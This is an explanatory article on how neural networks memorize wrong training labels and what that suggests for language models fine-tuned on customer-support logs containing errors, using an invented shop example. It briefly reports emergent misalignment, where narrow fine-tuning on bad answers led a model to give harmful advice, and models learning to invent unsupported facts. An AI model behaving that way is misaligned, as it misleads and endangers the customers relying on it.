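# Label-noise memorization in deep learning and what it predicts about language models trained on erroneous data

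## Wrong answers in training data and the question they raise

Label noise means wrong answers in a machine-learning model's training examples. Most large datasets contain some. The survey *Learning from Noisy Labels with Deep Neural Networks* (Song, Kim and colleagues, 2020) puts the share of corrupted labels in real-world datasets at 8.0% to 38.5%. Neural networks can fit such labels perfectly, even when the labels are assigned at random, but they usually learn the correct pattern from the rest of the data first. Most of these findings come from experiments on image classifiers.

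The same problem now arises when companies adapt language models to their own work by training them further on records of it. Customer support is a common case. Fin, which sells a customer-service agent, trains its models on de-identified data from past interactions. Barezi, Kabuo and Nerella (2026), in *Before the Ticket*, trained a model on 11,244 pairs of questions and answers from the help desk of Purdue University's research computing centre. Support staff make mistakes, and the mistakes stay in the logs. A model trained on those logs may memorize each mistake separately and repeat it only when a customer asks nearly the same question. Or it may learn a more general tendency to get details wrong, to make things up or, at worst, to give harmful advice on any subject.

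### Labels, loss and fine-tuning

A label is the answer a model is trained to give for a particular input. For a photograph, it is a class name such as "dog", and for a support ticket, it is the human agent's reply. A neural network computes its output from the input using many adjustable numbers called weights. A classifier outputs a probability for each class. Training adjusts the weights to make the labels more probable.

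The usual measure of how far the network still has to go is cross-entropy loss, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the label:

loss = −ln p(label | input)

A label with a probability of 0.9 costs 0.11, and a label with a probability of 0.01 costs 4.6. Gradient descent lowers this cost in small steps. The training program takes a batch of examples, works out for every weight how the average loss would change if that weight rose slightly (the gradient), and moves all the weights a little way in the direction that reduces the loss:

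new weights = old weights − learning rate × gradient of the average loss

The learning rate sets the size of the step. One run through the whole dataset is a pass, or epoch.

Nothing in this procedure checks whether a label is true. Cross-entropy adjusts the network most strongly toward labels to which it gives little probability, and many of those are wrong. In *Variation-Bounded Loss for Noise-Tolerant Learning*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) argue that this property causes much of the overfitting to noisy labels, because the slope of −ln p has size 1/p, which grows without limit as p approaches zero. Some of that growth cancels out when the slope is computed for the raw scores that the network converts into probabilities. The slope for the label's score has size 1 − p, which is 0.99 for the improbable label above and 0.1 for the probable one, so it is still about ten times as large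 for the wrong label. But the wrong label acts alone, and every correct example that uses the same weights works against it.

Language models learn in the same way from text. They read and write tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each position they give a probability to every possible next token. Pretraining applies the method to a vast general body of text. Fine-tuning is further training of an already trained model on a smaller, specialised dataset, and it often changes only a small set of added weights. In a support log the input is the ticket and the label is the whole reply, so the loss becomes a sum over the reply's tokens:

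loss = −Σ ln p(token | ticket, earlier tokens of the reply)

Barezi and colleagues computed the loss only on the reply, so their model was trained to answer tickets, not to write them. *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* (2026), which trained three language models on deliberately corrupted data, also computed the loss only on the reply.

A reply is rarely wrong throughout. Suppose a shop allows refunds within 14 days and an agent writes 30. If the reply has 60 tokens, and the model gives a probability of 0.02 to the "30" and 0.8 to each of the other 59 tokens, the wrong number accounts for 3.9 of a total loss of 17.1, a little under a quarter. Reducing the rest of the loss trains the model to greet, explain and close like a support agent. Artificial noise tends to be cruder. In *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning*, the procedure replaces the whole answer with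 the answer to some other question, so one corrupted example pairs a passage dating the Eiffel Tower to 1889 with the answer "the 10th century".

### Kinds of wrong label

Researchers classify label noise by what the chance of an error depends on.

With uniform noise, also called symmetric noise, the chance of a wrong label depends on neither the example nor its true class, and every wrong class is equally likely. If there are c classes and the noise rate (the share of examples with a wrong label) is τ, an example keeps its true label with probability 1 − τ and receives each of the other labels with probability τ/(c − 1). In a support log, the closest equivalents are mechanical slips, such as a mistyped digit in an order number or a link pasted from the wrong window. The match is loose because free text has no fixed list of classes.

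Class-dependent noise, or asymmetric noise, varies with the true answer. Song and colleagues give the example of a dog, which people confuse with a cat more often than with a fish. In the strictest version, pair noise, a given true label is only ever replaced by one particular wrong label. An out-of-date policy produces this kind of noise when the wrong replies all say "30 days" instead of the correct "14 days", rather than giving other wrong numbers such as "9 days".

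Instance-dependent noise varies with the details of the input as well. A customer who mentions two orders and asks about one is more likely to get a wrong reply than a customer who asks for the opening hours. Song and colleagues consider this model more realistic and note that most existing algorithms assume the simpler kinds.

Annotator-specific noise depends on who supplied the label. Dawson and Polikar (2021), in *Rethinking Noisy Label Models*, treat a dataset as a collection of separate piles, each labelled by one person with their own pattern of mistakes, so no example gets a second label. Support logs are similar because a ticket normally gets one answer from one agent. This makes them harder to clean than conventional crowdsourced data, where several people label the same item and a majority can outvote a bad labeller. Agents also differ in quality. *Generative AI in Action* (2026),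 a field study of Alibaba's customer service, found wide gaps in average customer ratings between the weakest and strongest fifths of agents, although ratings measure more than accuracy. Some errors are shared, and *Learning from Crowds by Modeling Common Confusions* (2020) separates this "common noise" from the individual noise of each annotator. In a support log, a policy that a whole team gets wrong would produce common noise, and a misunderstanding particular to one agent would produce individual noise.

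What a model can learn from errors depends on whether anything in the input predicts them. Scattered errors share no rule or source. Systematic errors follow from the input, as when every refund question is answered with the old rule. Source-linked errors are systematic errors that carry a recognisable mark of their origin. Uniform noise produces scattered errors, and class-dependent noise produces systematic ones. Annotator-specific noise produces source-linked errors if the annotator errs consistently and the log keeps some trace of who was writing. Instance-dependent noise can produce either scattered or systematic errors. For example, a ticket with two orders makes a mistake likely but may not determine which mistake.

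### A log of 10,000 tickets

An invented case makes the question concrete. An online shop fine-tunes a language model on 10,000 answered tickets. In 600 of them the reply is wrong, a noise rate of 6%. The errors fall into three groups that do not overlap:

- 300 are scattered slips, such as a wrong tracking link or a misread date, with no two alike.
- 200 repeat one superseded refund rule, 30 days instead of 14. The log holds 300 refund tickets, and the other 100 give the current rule.
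- 100 come from one agent, who tells customers that the warranty covers accidental damage. It does not, and the rest of the team answer correctly. This agent ends every message with the same unusual sign-off. The tickets run over several messages, so the sign-off already stands in the thread that the model reads before it produces the reply.

The noise rate is 6% overall but 67% among the refund tickets. For noise that varies by class or by input, the guarantees that Wang and colleagues prove require the true label to be more likely than any single wrong one for every input, and the refund tickets break that condition. A model that fits these tickets well will favour the wrong answer, 30 days, and the log contains nothing to correct it. Other tickets don't reinforce a wrong tracking link in this way.

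A human error rate of 6% is plausible and may be low. Stoianov, Tsymboi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Unreliable Operator References*, examined replies by human operators in a bank's referral programme. Their manual review suggested that operator errors affected at most about 5% of the examples inspected, though they did not measure the rate across the full log. Error rates can be much higher on harder questions. Bramwell, in *TIGTA Made 91 Surprise Visits to IRS Taxpayer Assistance Centers*, reports that US Treasury inspectors asked tax questions at walk-in offices and did not get correct guidance on tax law in 28 of the 61 visits where staff helped them.

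Outdated rules are also a common hazard. The Purdue team excluded an archive of 19,714 older tickets because much of it concerned retired hardware and documentation that no longer existed. Even in the newer tickets, the largest quality risk they found was "faithful reproduction of the wrong thing". For example, an engineer had truthfully written that a user's storage quota was now larger. That reply was correct in the log but is still a bad label, because a model cannot change anyone's quota and would be making a false claim if it repeated the sentence to the next user.

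### Isolated fact or disposition

Memorization means reproducing a training label that the general pattern in the data does not predict. Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Memorization in deep learning*, set out a formal version by the computer scientist Vitaly Feldman. Train the model many times with a given example and many times without it, and subtract:

memorization of (x, y) = P(model trained with the example answers y) − P(model trained without it answers y)

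If models trained on one misread date repeat it 80% of the time, and models trained without it produce it 1% of the time, the score is 0.79. Any one of the 200 tickets with the old refund rule scores near zero, because removing it changes almost nothing when 199 others contain the same rule. The model has learned the old rule without memorizing any single ticket in this sense. For language models, researchers replace the exact match with a graded measure such as the share of tokens predicted correctly.

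The score shows whether the model's answer on an example depends on having trained on that example. It does not measure how far the effect extends to other inputs, but four tests are useful for that.

1. The trained ticket: give the model a ticket from the log that had a wrong reply, word for word, and see whether the wrong answer returns.
2. Rewordings: ask the same thing in other words.
3. Untrained tickets of the same job: give it new questions about deliveries, refunds and accounts, and count mistakes of every sort.
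4. Unrelated prompts: ask for a recipe, some arithmetic or medical advice, and look for any change at all.

An isolated fact is a learned error that appears only on the trained ticket or close rewordings of it. A disposition is a learned tendency that appears on inputs unlike those that contained the errors, so it must show up in the third or fourth test. The refund rule is harder to classify because the model will repeat the 30 days on new refund tickets, even though it has learned a false rule about one topic rather than a general tendency. Breaking down the third test by topic distinguishes the two, since a false refund rule doesn't affect answers about deliveries. For the warranty errors, the useful comparison is between threads with the agent's sign-off and threads without it.

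All four tests need a second model for comparison, fine-tuned on the same 10,000 tickets with the 600 errors corrected, because fine-tuning changes behaviour even when every label is right. The third test also needs many new tickets. If the comparison model gets 2% of them wrong and the model trained on the errors gets 3% wrong, an evaluator needs nearly 4,000 tickets per model for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level. A spot check of 100 conversations would probably miss it.

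Three dispositions are worth looking for, and they would harm customers in different ways.

Carelessness here means an increased rate of mistakes about information in the model's input, such as copying an order number wrongly or answering only one of two questions. The word describes the pattern of errors, not a state of mind. If the model learns any disposition from the 300 scattered slips, carelessness is the natural candidate, because the slips have little in common except being wrong.

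Invention means stating specifics that have no source, such as a delivery date that appears in neither the ticket nor the shop's records. A model can learn it from correct replies as well as wrong ones. Stoianov and colleagues checked 8,680 factual claims from operators' replies against the documents and customer records available to their model, and found full support for only 74.8%. About half of the rest involved customer records that were missing or incomplete on the model's side. An operator who gave a delivery date had presumably read it off a screen, but the training example doesn't show where the date came from. Imitating such replies can teach the model to state facts it cannot check. An increase in invention after fine-tuning is therefore only weak evidence that the 600 errors caused it, unless the model trained on corrected tickets invents less.

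Evaluators can count carelessness and invention separately, at least roughly. When Stoianov and colleagues fine-tuned a model on filtered answers from a stronger model, an automated judge flagged 10.2% of its text answers for distorting the evidence and 6.0% for bringing in outside knowledge. Some answers were flagged for both. Wrong operator replies did not cause these errors, because the training answers came from the stronger model.

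Broad misalignment is harmful or malicious behaviour on prompts unrelated to support. Researchers call it emergent misalignment when it follows fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad answers. *How Much of Your Data Can Suck?* (2025) reports a loss of safety in OpenAI's GPT-4o with as little as 10% incorrect data. The fourth test matters most here, because a model could handle every refund correctly and still give dangerous medical advice.

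### Why results from classifiers may not carry over

The classic experiments on wrong labels train a classifier from random weights, with a fixed list of classes, for dozens or hundreds of passes over the data. A support model differs in all three respects.

A pretrained language model can already give many of the right answers before fine-tuning. In *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning*, the small model Qwen2-0.5B correctly classified 70% of reviews as positive or negative before any fine-tuning. Llama-2-7B, a larger model, scored 1% before fine-tuning and 94% after fine-tuning on clean data. Guessing would have scored about 50%, so the 1% probably reflects answers in the wrong format more than an inability to classify the reviews, and much of the gain probably came from learning the format. This kind of prior knowledge should make a wrong label about a well-known matter stand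 out as an exception. It helps much less with whether the right number is 14 days or 30, which only the shop's own documents can settle. If the pretraining text included an old copy of the shop's website, prior knowledge may even make the model more likely to give the wrong number.

Replies are also long, and many different replies to the same ticket are acceptable. The error may be one token out of sixty, so a model can learn nearly everything in a bad reply without learning the mistake. But a wrong reply may also be curt, hasty or confident without grounds, and the model trains on those features along with the wrong fact. The label "cat" on a picture of a dog has no such features and gives no hint of how the mistake came about. Wrong replies therefore give a model more from which to form a disposition than a classifier's labels do.

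Another factor is the number of passes over the training data. Barezi and colleagues' model reached its lowest loss on unseen tickets, 1.10 per token, at the end of the second pass. In the third pass, the loss fell to about 0.70 on the training replies but rose to about 1.17 on unseen ones. At those losses, the model gave a typical token a probability of about 0.50 in the training replies and 0.31 in the unseen ones. They took this as the start of memorization and kept the model from the second pass. Other teams train for similarly short periods. *Can LLM Agents Resolve Service Failures?* (2026) used two passes over 5,125 customer-service examples. *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* used two or three passes in seven of its nine combinations of model and task, and 10 and 30 in the other two.

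Over two passes, the shop's model would train on each scattered slip twice and on the old refund rule 400 times. A classifier trained for 100 passes trains on every wrong label 100 times. Stopping early gives the model fewer chances to memorize the slips, but it does little to keep the model from learning the old refund rule, which appears in two thirds of the refund tickets and so is repeated many times even in the first pass.

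## Experiments with randomly wrong labels

Statisticians traditionally advised against models with more adjustable weights than training examples, because such a model can fit the noise in its data along with the pattern. Researchers who built image networks ignored this advice and still got good results on new pictures. One explanation was that gradient descent, working on natural images, never finds weights that fit noise. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues tested this in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016) by training networks on random labels.

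### Labels that carry no information

"Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization" (Zhang et al., 2017) replaced every label in CIFAR-10, a collection with 50,000 small training photographs in ten classes, with a class drawn at random. About a tenth of the labels stayed correct by chance. All five networks tested fitted at least 99.3% of the random labels, and three fitted every one. On new photographs they scored about 10%, the same as guessing. With the true labels and the same training settings, the best of the five, a small version of Inception, scored 86%.

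The result held on a much larger scale. An Inception network fitted 95.2% of random labels on ImageNet, which has about 1.28 million training photographs in 1,000 classes. Zhang and colleagues then added two standard restraints: weight decay, which pulls the weights toward zero, and dropout, which disables random parts of the network at each step. The network still fitted 91.2%. Random labels took longer to fit than true ones, but only by a small constant factor. On CIFAR-10, the network went through the whole training set several times before it made progress, then converged quickly. Learning one random label doesn't help a network predict any other, so it can learn each one only by repetition.

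When Zhang and colleagues randomized only some of the CIFAR-10 labels, the networks again fitted the entire training set. Their error on new photographs rose steadily with the share of random labels, up to 90%, the error rate of random guessing.

Zhang and colleagues also proved that a two-layer network with 2n + d weights can assign any set of labels to n inputs of d numbers each. For CIFAR-10, with 50,000 photographs of 2,352 numbers each after cropping, that comes to 102,352 weights. The small Inception network had 1,649,402. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) concludes from the experiments that a network's design cannot by itself explain why it generalizes well, not that deep networks generalize badly. An explanation must also include the data, the training procedure or the particular weights that training finds.

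### A hundred random labels for every correct one

In those experiments, more noise also meant fewer correct examples. To add noise without removing correct examples, Rolnick, Veit and colleagues (*Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise*, 2017) kept every correctly labelled image and added α randomly labelled ones for each. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, a four-layer network still classified 91% of new digits correctly at α = 100. On CIFAR-10, a 101-layer network reached 85% accuracy at α = 10. On ImageNet, an 18-layer network had the right class among its top five predictions 70% of the time at α = 5.

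At α = 100, the correct class has almost no lead. The added images were repeats of the originals, so each original image came with 101 labels. On average, 11 of them were correct (the original label and ten random ones that happened to be right), and each of the nine wrong classes got 10. Each count varies by about 3 by chance, so the labels on one image usually don't reveal its class. The correct class's lead shows only across many images of the same digit, and the network learned it from those.

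About 89% of the labels in that experiment were wrong, which is close to the theoretical limit. *Deep Learning is Provably Robust to Symmetric Label Noise* (Priebe, Huang and colleagues, 2022) proves that with uniform noise over K classes, certain networks approach the best possible accuracy as the data grows, if the noise rate is below (K − 1)/K. For ten classes the limit is 90%, where the correct label stops being the most common one.

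This tolerance requires a lot of data. To reach 90% accuracy on MNIST, Rolnick and colleagues needed about 2,000 correct labels at α = 10 and 10,000 at α = 50. They suggest that random labels in a batch pull the weights in different directions and roughly cancel, while correct labels pull them in the same direction. Consistent with this, accuracy under noise improved as they raised the batch size from 32 to 256.

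The effect also depended on the kind of image that was mislabelled. Randomly labelled pictures from CIFAR-100, a similar collection with other classes, reduced a CIFAR-10 network's accuracy only about half as much as mislabelled CIFAR-10 pictures did. Randomly labelled static did not lower it at all. In a further test on MNIST, the wrong labels were concentrated in particular classes, and accuracy stayed high as long as the correct label was still the most common by a small margin. The invented shop's 300 scattered slips are well within these limits, but its old refund rule is outside them.

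These experiments measure whether a network still learns the correct pattern despite the wrong labels. They show little about whether it also memorizes those labels, because no network can reproduce all the labels when one image has 101 conflicting ones.

### Correct answers first, wrong labels later

In *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks*, Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2017) studied the order in which networks learn. They randomized 20% to 80% of the labels in MNIST and CIFAR-10 and tracked accuracy during training. Accuracy on held-out images peaked before the networks had fitted most of the training labels, then declined as they fitted the rest.

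Two further measurements suggest why. Arpit and colleagues trained a network 100 times, each time from a different random starting point and for one pass through the data. With real data, the network classified many images correctly in nearly every run and others incorrectly in nearly every run, which suggests that some images fit simple patterns much better than others. With random data, the images differed much less. The researchers also counted the images for which a tiny change to the pixels flips the predicted class. This count rose sharply as the network went from learning the pattern to memorizing the noise, a sign that it was drawing more complicated boundaries between the classes to fit the exceptions.

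In *Early-Learning Regularization Prevents Memorization of Noisy Labels*, Liu, Razavian and colleagues (2020) trained a 34-layer network on CIFAR-10 after flipping 40% of the labels at random. They plotted how often the network predicted the true class, the wrong label it was given or some third class for the mislabelled pictures. Early in training it predicted the true class for many of these pictures, although it had never received their true labels. Later that share fell as the network learned to predict the wrong labels instead. Liu and colleagues also proved that both phases occur in a simple linear model.

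*An Information Budget for Label-Noise Memorization, and What Statistical Complexity Tracks* (Baygorrea and Gomes, 2026) gives figures for the whole curve. Its network had two hidden layers and was trained on 60,000 MNIST digits for 200 passes in batches of 256, with ten runs at each rate of uniform label noise.

| Noise rate | Mislabelled digits read correctly after pass 5 | Wrong labels memorized after pass 200 | Best accuracy on new digits | Accuracy on new digits after pass 200 |
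|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 96.3% | 97.9% | 97.3% | 85.5% |
| 40% | 95.7% | 98.0% | 96.5% | 65.9% |
| 60% | 93.8% | 97.4% | 94.8% | 43.0% |
| 80% | 82.8% | 96.2% | 86.3% | 20.0% |

At 20% label noise, accuracy on new digits was highest around pass 6. The network had memorized a tenth of the wrong labels by pass 11, half by pass 18 and nine tenths by pass 44. When trained on clean labels, it finished at 98.5% accuracy.

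### How far a memorized error spreads

The last column of the table is direct evidence on whether memorized errors act as isolated facts or as dispositions. Accuracy on new digits fell from its peak, whereas it would have stayed close to that peak if each memorized error had affected only its own image. At the higher noise rates, the network's error rate on new digits ended near the noise rate. A program that copied the label of the most similar training image would produce much the same result.

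*Deep Double Descent via Smooth Interpolation* (2022) found something similar in large networks trained on photographs. The networks confidently gave the wrong label both for a mislabelled picture and for inputs very close to it. At 20% noise, the MNIST training set contains 12,000 mislabelled digits, so many new digits probably lie close to one. In a support model, this spillover would cause more mistakes on tickets outside the training set. It would look like general unreliability, even if every mistake came from a memorized error in a similar ticket. An evaluator could distinguish these causes by checking whether the new mistakes cluster around the topics of the erroneous training tickets.

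Memorizing wrong labels does not always make a model less accurate on new examples. In *Reason to Rote* (2025), small transformers (the network design used in language models) were trained on sums, some of which had wrong answers as labels. The models first gave the correct answers to these mislabelled sums, then memorized the wrong ones, and still kept near-perfect accuracy on new sums.

Baygorrea and Gomes also trained networks that were truly disposed to be wrong. In one set of runs, they gave every training digit an incorrect label. The network then read only 0.5% of new digits correctly, far below the 10% that guessing would give. The true class was the only label a digit never received, and the network learned to avoid it. When they drew the labels from all ten classes, so that about a tenth were right, accuracy on new digits was 10.1%. With uniform noise over ten classes, this reversal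 requires a noise rate above 90%, far higher than the shop's 6%, because only then is the true class rarer than any single wrong one.

So a network can memorize thousands of arbitrary errors and, at moderate noise rates, still follow the rule on most inputs. But the errors in these experiments were generated independently at random, so they had no common author or cause from which a network could learn anything more general. The experiments also did not test behaviour outside the task. A digit classifier can only choose among ten digits, so it cannot give harmful advice. *What Do Neural Networks Learn When Trained With Random Labels?* (2020) comes closest to such a test. It trained networks on random labels and then trained them again on new images. The first round of training sometimes helped the second and sometimes hurt it, but this measures how well a network learns its next task, not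 how it behaves on unrelated requests.

### An exception to the usual order

Liu and Lu (2026), in *Unveiling Memorization–Generalization Coexistence*, report a case in which networks learn the wrong labels first. Their main task is modular addition, which here means adding two numbers between 0 and 112 and keeping the remainder after division by 113, so that 100 + 50 gives 37. They trained small networks on half of the 12,769 possible sums, after replacing a share of the answers with random wrong ones. They used full-batch training, in which every update draws on the entire training set. Accuracy on the wrong answers rose slightly earlier than on the correct ones. This happened with several versions of gradient descent, and the gap was larger at lower noise rates.

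Their explanation compares how much one update helps each example. Let g_correct be the summed gradient of all the correct examples and g_wrong that of all the wrong ones. For a small step, the average gain per wrong example is proportional to

g_wrong · (g_correct + g_wrong) / number of wrong examples

and the gain per correct example has the same form, with the roles exchanged. The dot product is large when two directions agree. At the start of training, Liu and Lu found that the two groups pulled partly against each other, but that the combined update still helped both. The wrong group is small, so its total gain is shared among few examples, and each can receive a larger push.

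However, the small number of wrong examples cannot produce the effect alone. The conflict between the groups subtracts the same amount from both totals, so each wrong example loses more because there are fewer of them. For the wrong labels to come out ahead, they must reinforce themselves more strongly per example than the correct ones do. The account doesn't explain why they would. The task may be part of the reason. Liu and Lu's networks fitted their training answers long before they could solve new sums, so at this stage they were memorizing the correct answers too and had no general rule that favoured the correct ones.

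The evidence from images is weaker. Liu and Lu repeated the test on MNIST with 5% noise, and after the first full-batch pass the network matched 10.87% of the wrong labels and only 2.86% of the correct ones. Chance would produce about the same result. A network that misreads 97.14% of digits, regardless of whether their labels are wrong, will match a randomly chosen wrong label about 10.8% of the time, because each digit has nine possible wrong labels. Baygorrea and Gomes define this chance level formally and correct for it. By the second pass, Liu and Lu's network matched 46% of the correct labels and 6% of the wrong ones. In the arithmetic task, a wrong answer has 112 possible values, so a network would match less than 1% of the wrong labels by chance, which is too few to explain the early rise.

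Small batches weaken the effect. In full-batch training, every update includes all the wrong labels and pushes the network toward the same errors. In small batches, the wrong labels differ from one update to the next, and an update that helps the network memorize one of them generally doesn't help it memorize the others. If the shop trained in batches of 32, a batch would contain about one scattered slip on average, and each slip would appear in only one of the 313 batches in each pass through the data. Liu and Lu's result therefore gives little reason to expect a support model to learn its slips first.

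Rolnick and colleagues found that larger batches improved accuracy on new images after training on many conflicting labels, which cancel better in a large batch. Liu and Lu instead gave each sum one fixed answer and measured which answers the network fitted first.

### Larger networks and prior knowledge

Liu and Lu also varied the size of the hidden layer from 17 units to 4,097. Error on new sums rose as the networks approached the interpolation threshold, the size at which they could just fit every training answer, and fell again beyond it. Researchers call this pattern double descent. *The Effect of Label Noise on the Information Content of Neural Representations* (2025) notes in its review of earlier work that label noise raises the peak in error around the threshold.

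Networks well below the threshold fit mostly the correct labels. In *Deep Double Descent via Smooth Interpolation*, small networks had close to zero accuracy on the wrong ones. Well above the threshold, a network can fit both. Arpit and colleagues had already found that noisy versions of MNIST needed larger networks, and they suggested that extra capacity lets a network fit the exceptions without disturbing the pattern. A network canKeep the pattern even when its answers no longer show it. Liu and Lu recovered the addition rule from networks trained with 80% wrong answers, and Ketha and Ramaswamy (2025), in *Decoding Generalization from Memorization in Deep Neural Networks*, found usable knowledge of the true classes inside image networks that had memorized random labels.

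Larger networks don't always do better. Arpit and colleagues saw no relation between capacity and accuracy when they randomized labels on CIFAR-10. In *Investigating the Impact of Model Width and Density on Generalization*, Xue, Whitecross and Mirzasoleiman (2022) found that with enough noise relative to the amount of data, error rises again for the widest networks, so a medium width does best. This can happen at a noise rate of only 20%. More data reduces the effect, while stronger weight decay increases it. Larger networks are therefore a reasonable choice when errors are scattered and correct examples are plentiful. It is uncertain whether this applies to the shop, because a model that trains for only two passes may never fit all its training examples.

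What the network had already learned may matter more for fine-tuning. In *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Track Memorization*, Forouzesh, Sedghi and Thiran (2022) took two image networks, one trained on clean CIFAR-10 labels and one trained with 50% label noise, and trained each on one photograph of a deer labeled "cat". The network trained on clean labels took 99 steps to memorize the wrong label, while the one trained on noisy labels took 2. They support the comparison with further examples and a proof for simple networks.

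A pretrained language model should likewise resist errors that contradict what it already knows, but not a wrong tracking link.

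## Theory of why correct patterns are usually learned first

Much of early learning, the phase in which a network predicts correct answers even for mislabelled examples, follows from counting.

### Counting answers

Suppose the shop's log holds 100 tickets about resetting a password. In 97 of them the reply is right, and the other three contain unrelated slips. Suppose also that the model cannot tell these tickets apart, so it has to give the same probabilities for all of them. If n_k of the n replies give answer k, and the model gives that answer a probability of q_k, the total loss is

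loss = −Σ n_k ln q_k

which is lowest when q_k = n_k/n. The model does best by giving 0.97 to the right answer and 0.01 to each slip, for a total loss of 16.8. Raising the right answer to 0.999 would increase the total to 24.1, because the slips would become so improbable.

A model that always gives its most probable answer would then get every password ticket right, while one that samples its answers from these probabilities would get 3% wrong, as the agents did.

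For the refund tickets, the same rule gives 0.67 to the superseded 30 days and 0.33 to the correct 14, so a model that gives its most probable answer will be wrong every time. Even if 40 of the 100 password tickets contained slips, no two of them alike, the right answer would still lead by 0.60 to 0.01. The model's top answer depends on which answer is most common within each kind of input, meaning any group of inputs that the model treats alike, and not on the log's overall noise rate of 6%.

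Liu and Lu's arithmetic experiments contain real cases of this. They suggest that networks too small to fit every training answer lower their confidence to match the share of correct labels. In another variant, the network was designed to treat a + b and b + a identically, so it could not memorize a wrong answer given to only one of them.

The ticket example also shows how the balance shifts during training. Each correct ticket pushes the right answer's score up with a force of 1 − p, and each slip pushes it down with a force of p, where p is the probability the model gives to the right answer. If the model starts with 0.25 on each of the four answers, the 97 correct tickets push up with a total force of 97 × 0.75 = 72.75, and the 3 slips push down with 3 × 0.25 = 0.75. At p = 0.97, both totals are 2.91, and the slips account for 13.8 of the remaining loss of 16.8. From here, the model can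 reduce its loss only by finding something that distinguishes those three tickets from the rest.

### A linear model of early learning

The linear model of Liu and colleagues is a classifier with no hidden layers. Its inputs are points in d dimensions that form two clusters, centred on v and −v, where v is a vector of length 1. Each point deviates from its centre at random, by a small amount σ in every dimension. Over many dimensions these deviations add up, so a typical point lies much farther from its own centre than the two centres lie from each other. The deviation carries no information about the class, but it is unique to each point, so a classifier can use it to memorize that point's label.

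With probability Δ, a coin toss replaces the true label. Half of the tosses give the true label anyway, so the share of wrong labels is Δ/2. With Δ = 0.4, for example, 20% of the labels are wrong.

The gradient for the weights of class c is

gradient = average over examples of (p_c − y_c) × x

where x is the input, p_c is the probability that the classifier gives to class c, and y_c is 1 if the label is c and 0 if it is not. Each example therefore moves the weights along its own input, with a force equal to the classifier's current error on that label.

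At the start, the weights are random and every predicted probability is close to 0.5, so all examples push on the weights about equally. Correctly labelled examples push them toward v, and mislabelled ones push them away from it. With 20% wrong labels, the net push per example is 0.8 × 0.5 − 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.3 toward v. The random deviations point in different directions, so they add up to little in any one direction. The classifier therefore learns v first and initially predicts the true class of the mislabelled points.

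As it does so, the correct examples push less. If the classifier gave every example's true class the same probability p, the correct examples would together push along v with a force of 0.8 × (1 − p), and the wrong ones would push against it with 0.2 × p. These forces cancel at p = 0.8, which is also the fraction of labels that are correct. At that point, each wrong example pushes with a force of 0.8 and each correct one with 0.2. Progress along v stops, but each example still pushes along its own deviation. The mislabelled examples push four times as hard, so the classifier begins to fit them one by one.

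Liu and colleagues proved several parts of this account for large datasets and small σ. In the early phase, every step has a correlation of at least 1/6 with v, whereas a random direction in a high-dimensional space has almost none. Accuracy on the mislabelled points, measured against their true classes, rises from about 50% to more than 99.99%. Over the same steps, the average squared force of the correctly labelled examples falls and that of the mislabelled ones rises. If training continues indefinitely, the classifier fits every wrong label. Fitting them all requires enough dimensions to separate the points by their given labels, and the theorem assumes that d is between (1 − Δ/2) and 1 times the number of examples.

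The proof covers the beginning of training and its limit, but it doesn't establish when the wrong labels begin to dominate. The numerical illustration uses 50 points in 100 dimensions, which is outside the theorem's range, but it shows the same two phases. Liu and colleagues also used the analysis to design a regularizer, an extra term in the loss that keeps the network's predictions close to its early ones.

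Early learning in this model depends on a direction that the correct examples share from the first step. Liu and Lu's sums probably had no such direction, which fits their finding that wrong answers rose slightly ahead of correct ones.

### Signal and noise in a small network

A neural network learns its own features, unlike a linear classifier, which only weighs the features it receives. Han, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Role of Label Noise in the Feature Learning Process*, analysed a two-layer convolutional network, a simple form of the networks used on images. Each input has two patches. One contains the signal, a fixed pattern μ multiplied by the true class y, which is +1 or −1. The other contains random noise ξ, which is unrelated to the class. In a support ticket, the signal would be the customer's problem and the noise would be incidental details such as a name or an order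 number.

A true +1 receives the label −1 with probability τ₊, and a true −1 receives the label +1 with probability τ₋. Both rates are below one half. Han and colleagues split the network's weights into a part that has grown along the signal, with strength γ, and a separate part for the noise patch of each training example i, with strength ρ_i. Up to a small error, and averaged over the network's units, the output in favour of the given label is

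correctly labelled example: γ + ρ_i

mislabelled example: ρ_i − γ

Learning the signal and memorizing the noise patch both help the network fit a correct label. When the label is wrong, they oppose each other, and the network fits it only if ρ_i exceeds γ.

Theorem 4.1 describes the network at step T₁, the end of the early stage. By then, γ > ρ_i for every example. Also, ỹ_i f(x_i) ≥ 0 for all correctly labelled examples and ỹ_i f(x_i) ≤ 0 for all mislabelled ones, where ỹ_i is the given label and f(x_i) is the network's output. The network's predictions therefore match every correct label and differ from every wrong one.

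Theorem 4.2 describes a later step t*, when the training loss has fallen below any small value ε chosen in advance. The network still gets all the correctly labelled examples right. For a fixed share τ′ of the training set, where 0 < τ′ ≤ (τ₊ + τ₋)/2, the label is wrong and the average ρ_i now exceeds the average γ, so that ỹ_i f(x_i) > 0 and the network repeats the wrong label. The error rate on test data is then at least

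0.5 × min{τ₊, τ₋}

With flip rates of 10% and 20%, for instance, the network would misclassify at least 5% of test inputs.

That bound depends on an unusual choice of test data. Each test input combines the correct signal with the noise patch of a randomly chosen training example, plus an equal amount of fresh noise. Han and colleagues chose this to imitate irrelevant features that recur in real data, such as backgrounds in photographs. So some test inputs contain a patch that the network has memorized with a wrong label, as if a new message to the shop quoted an old order number. The argument gives no lower bound for new noise patches. Two random patches in 2,000 dimensions typically have a correlation of only about 0.02, so a single memorized patch would barely affect the answer on a new one. The theorem therefore shows that memorized errors recur when test inputs repeat the incidental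 details of mislabeled examples, but it is compatible with errors that otherwise stay isolated.

Stopping at T₁ avoids the damage. The test error is then at most exp(−d/(C′n)), where n is the number of examples, d is the dimension of a patch and C′ is a constant. The theory requires d to be larger than about n². Also at T₁, a loss threshold of ln 2 (about 0.69) separates all correct labels from all wrong ones, because it corresponds to a probability of one half. Without wrong labels, the network can train until the loss converges and still do well on test data, so training for a long time does not cause the harm by itself.

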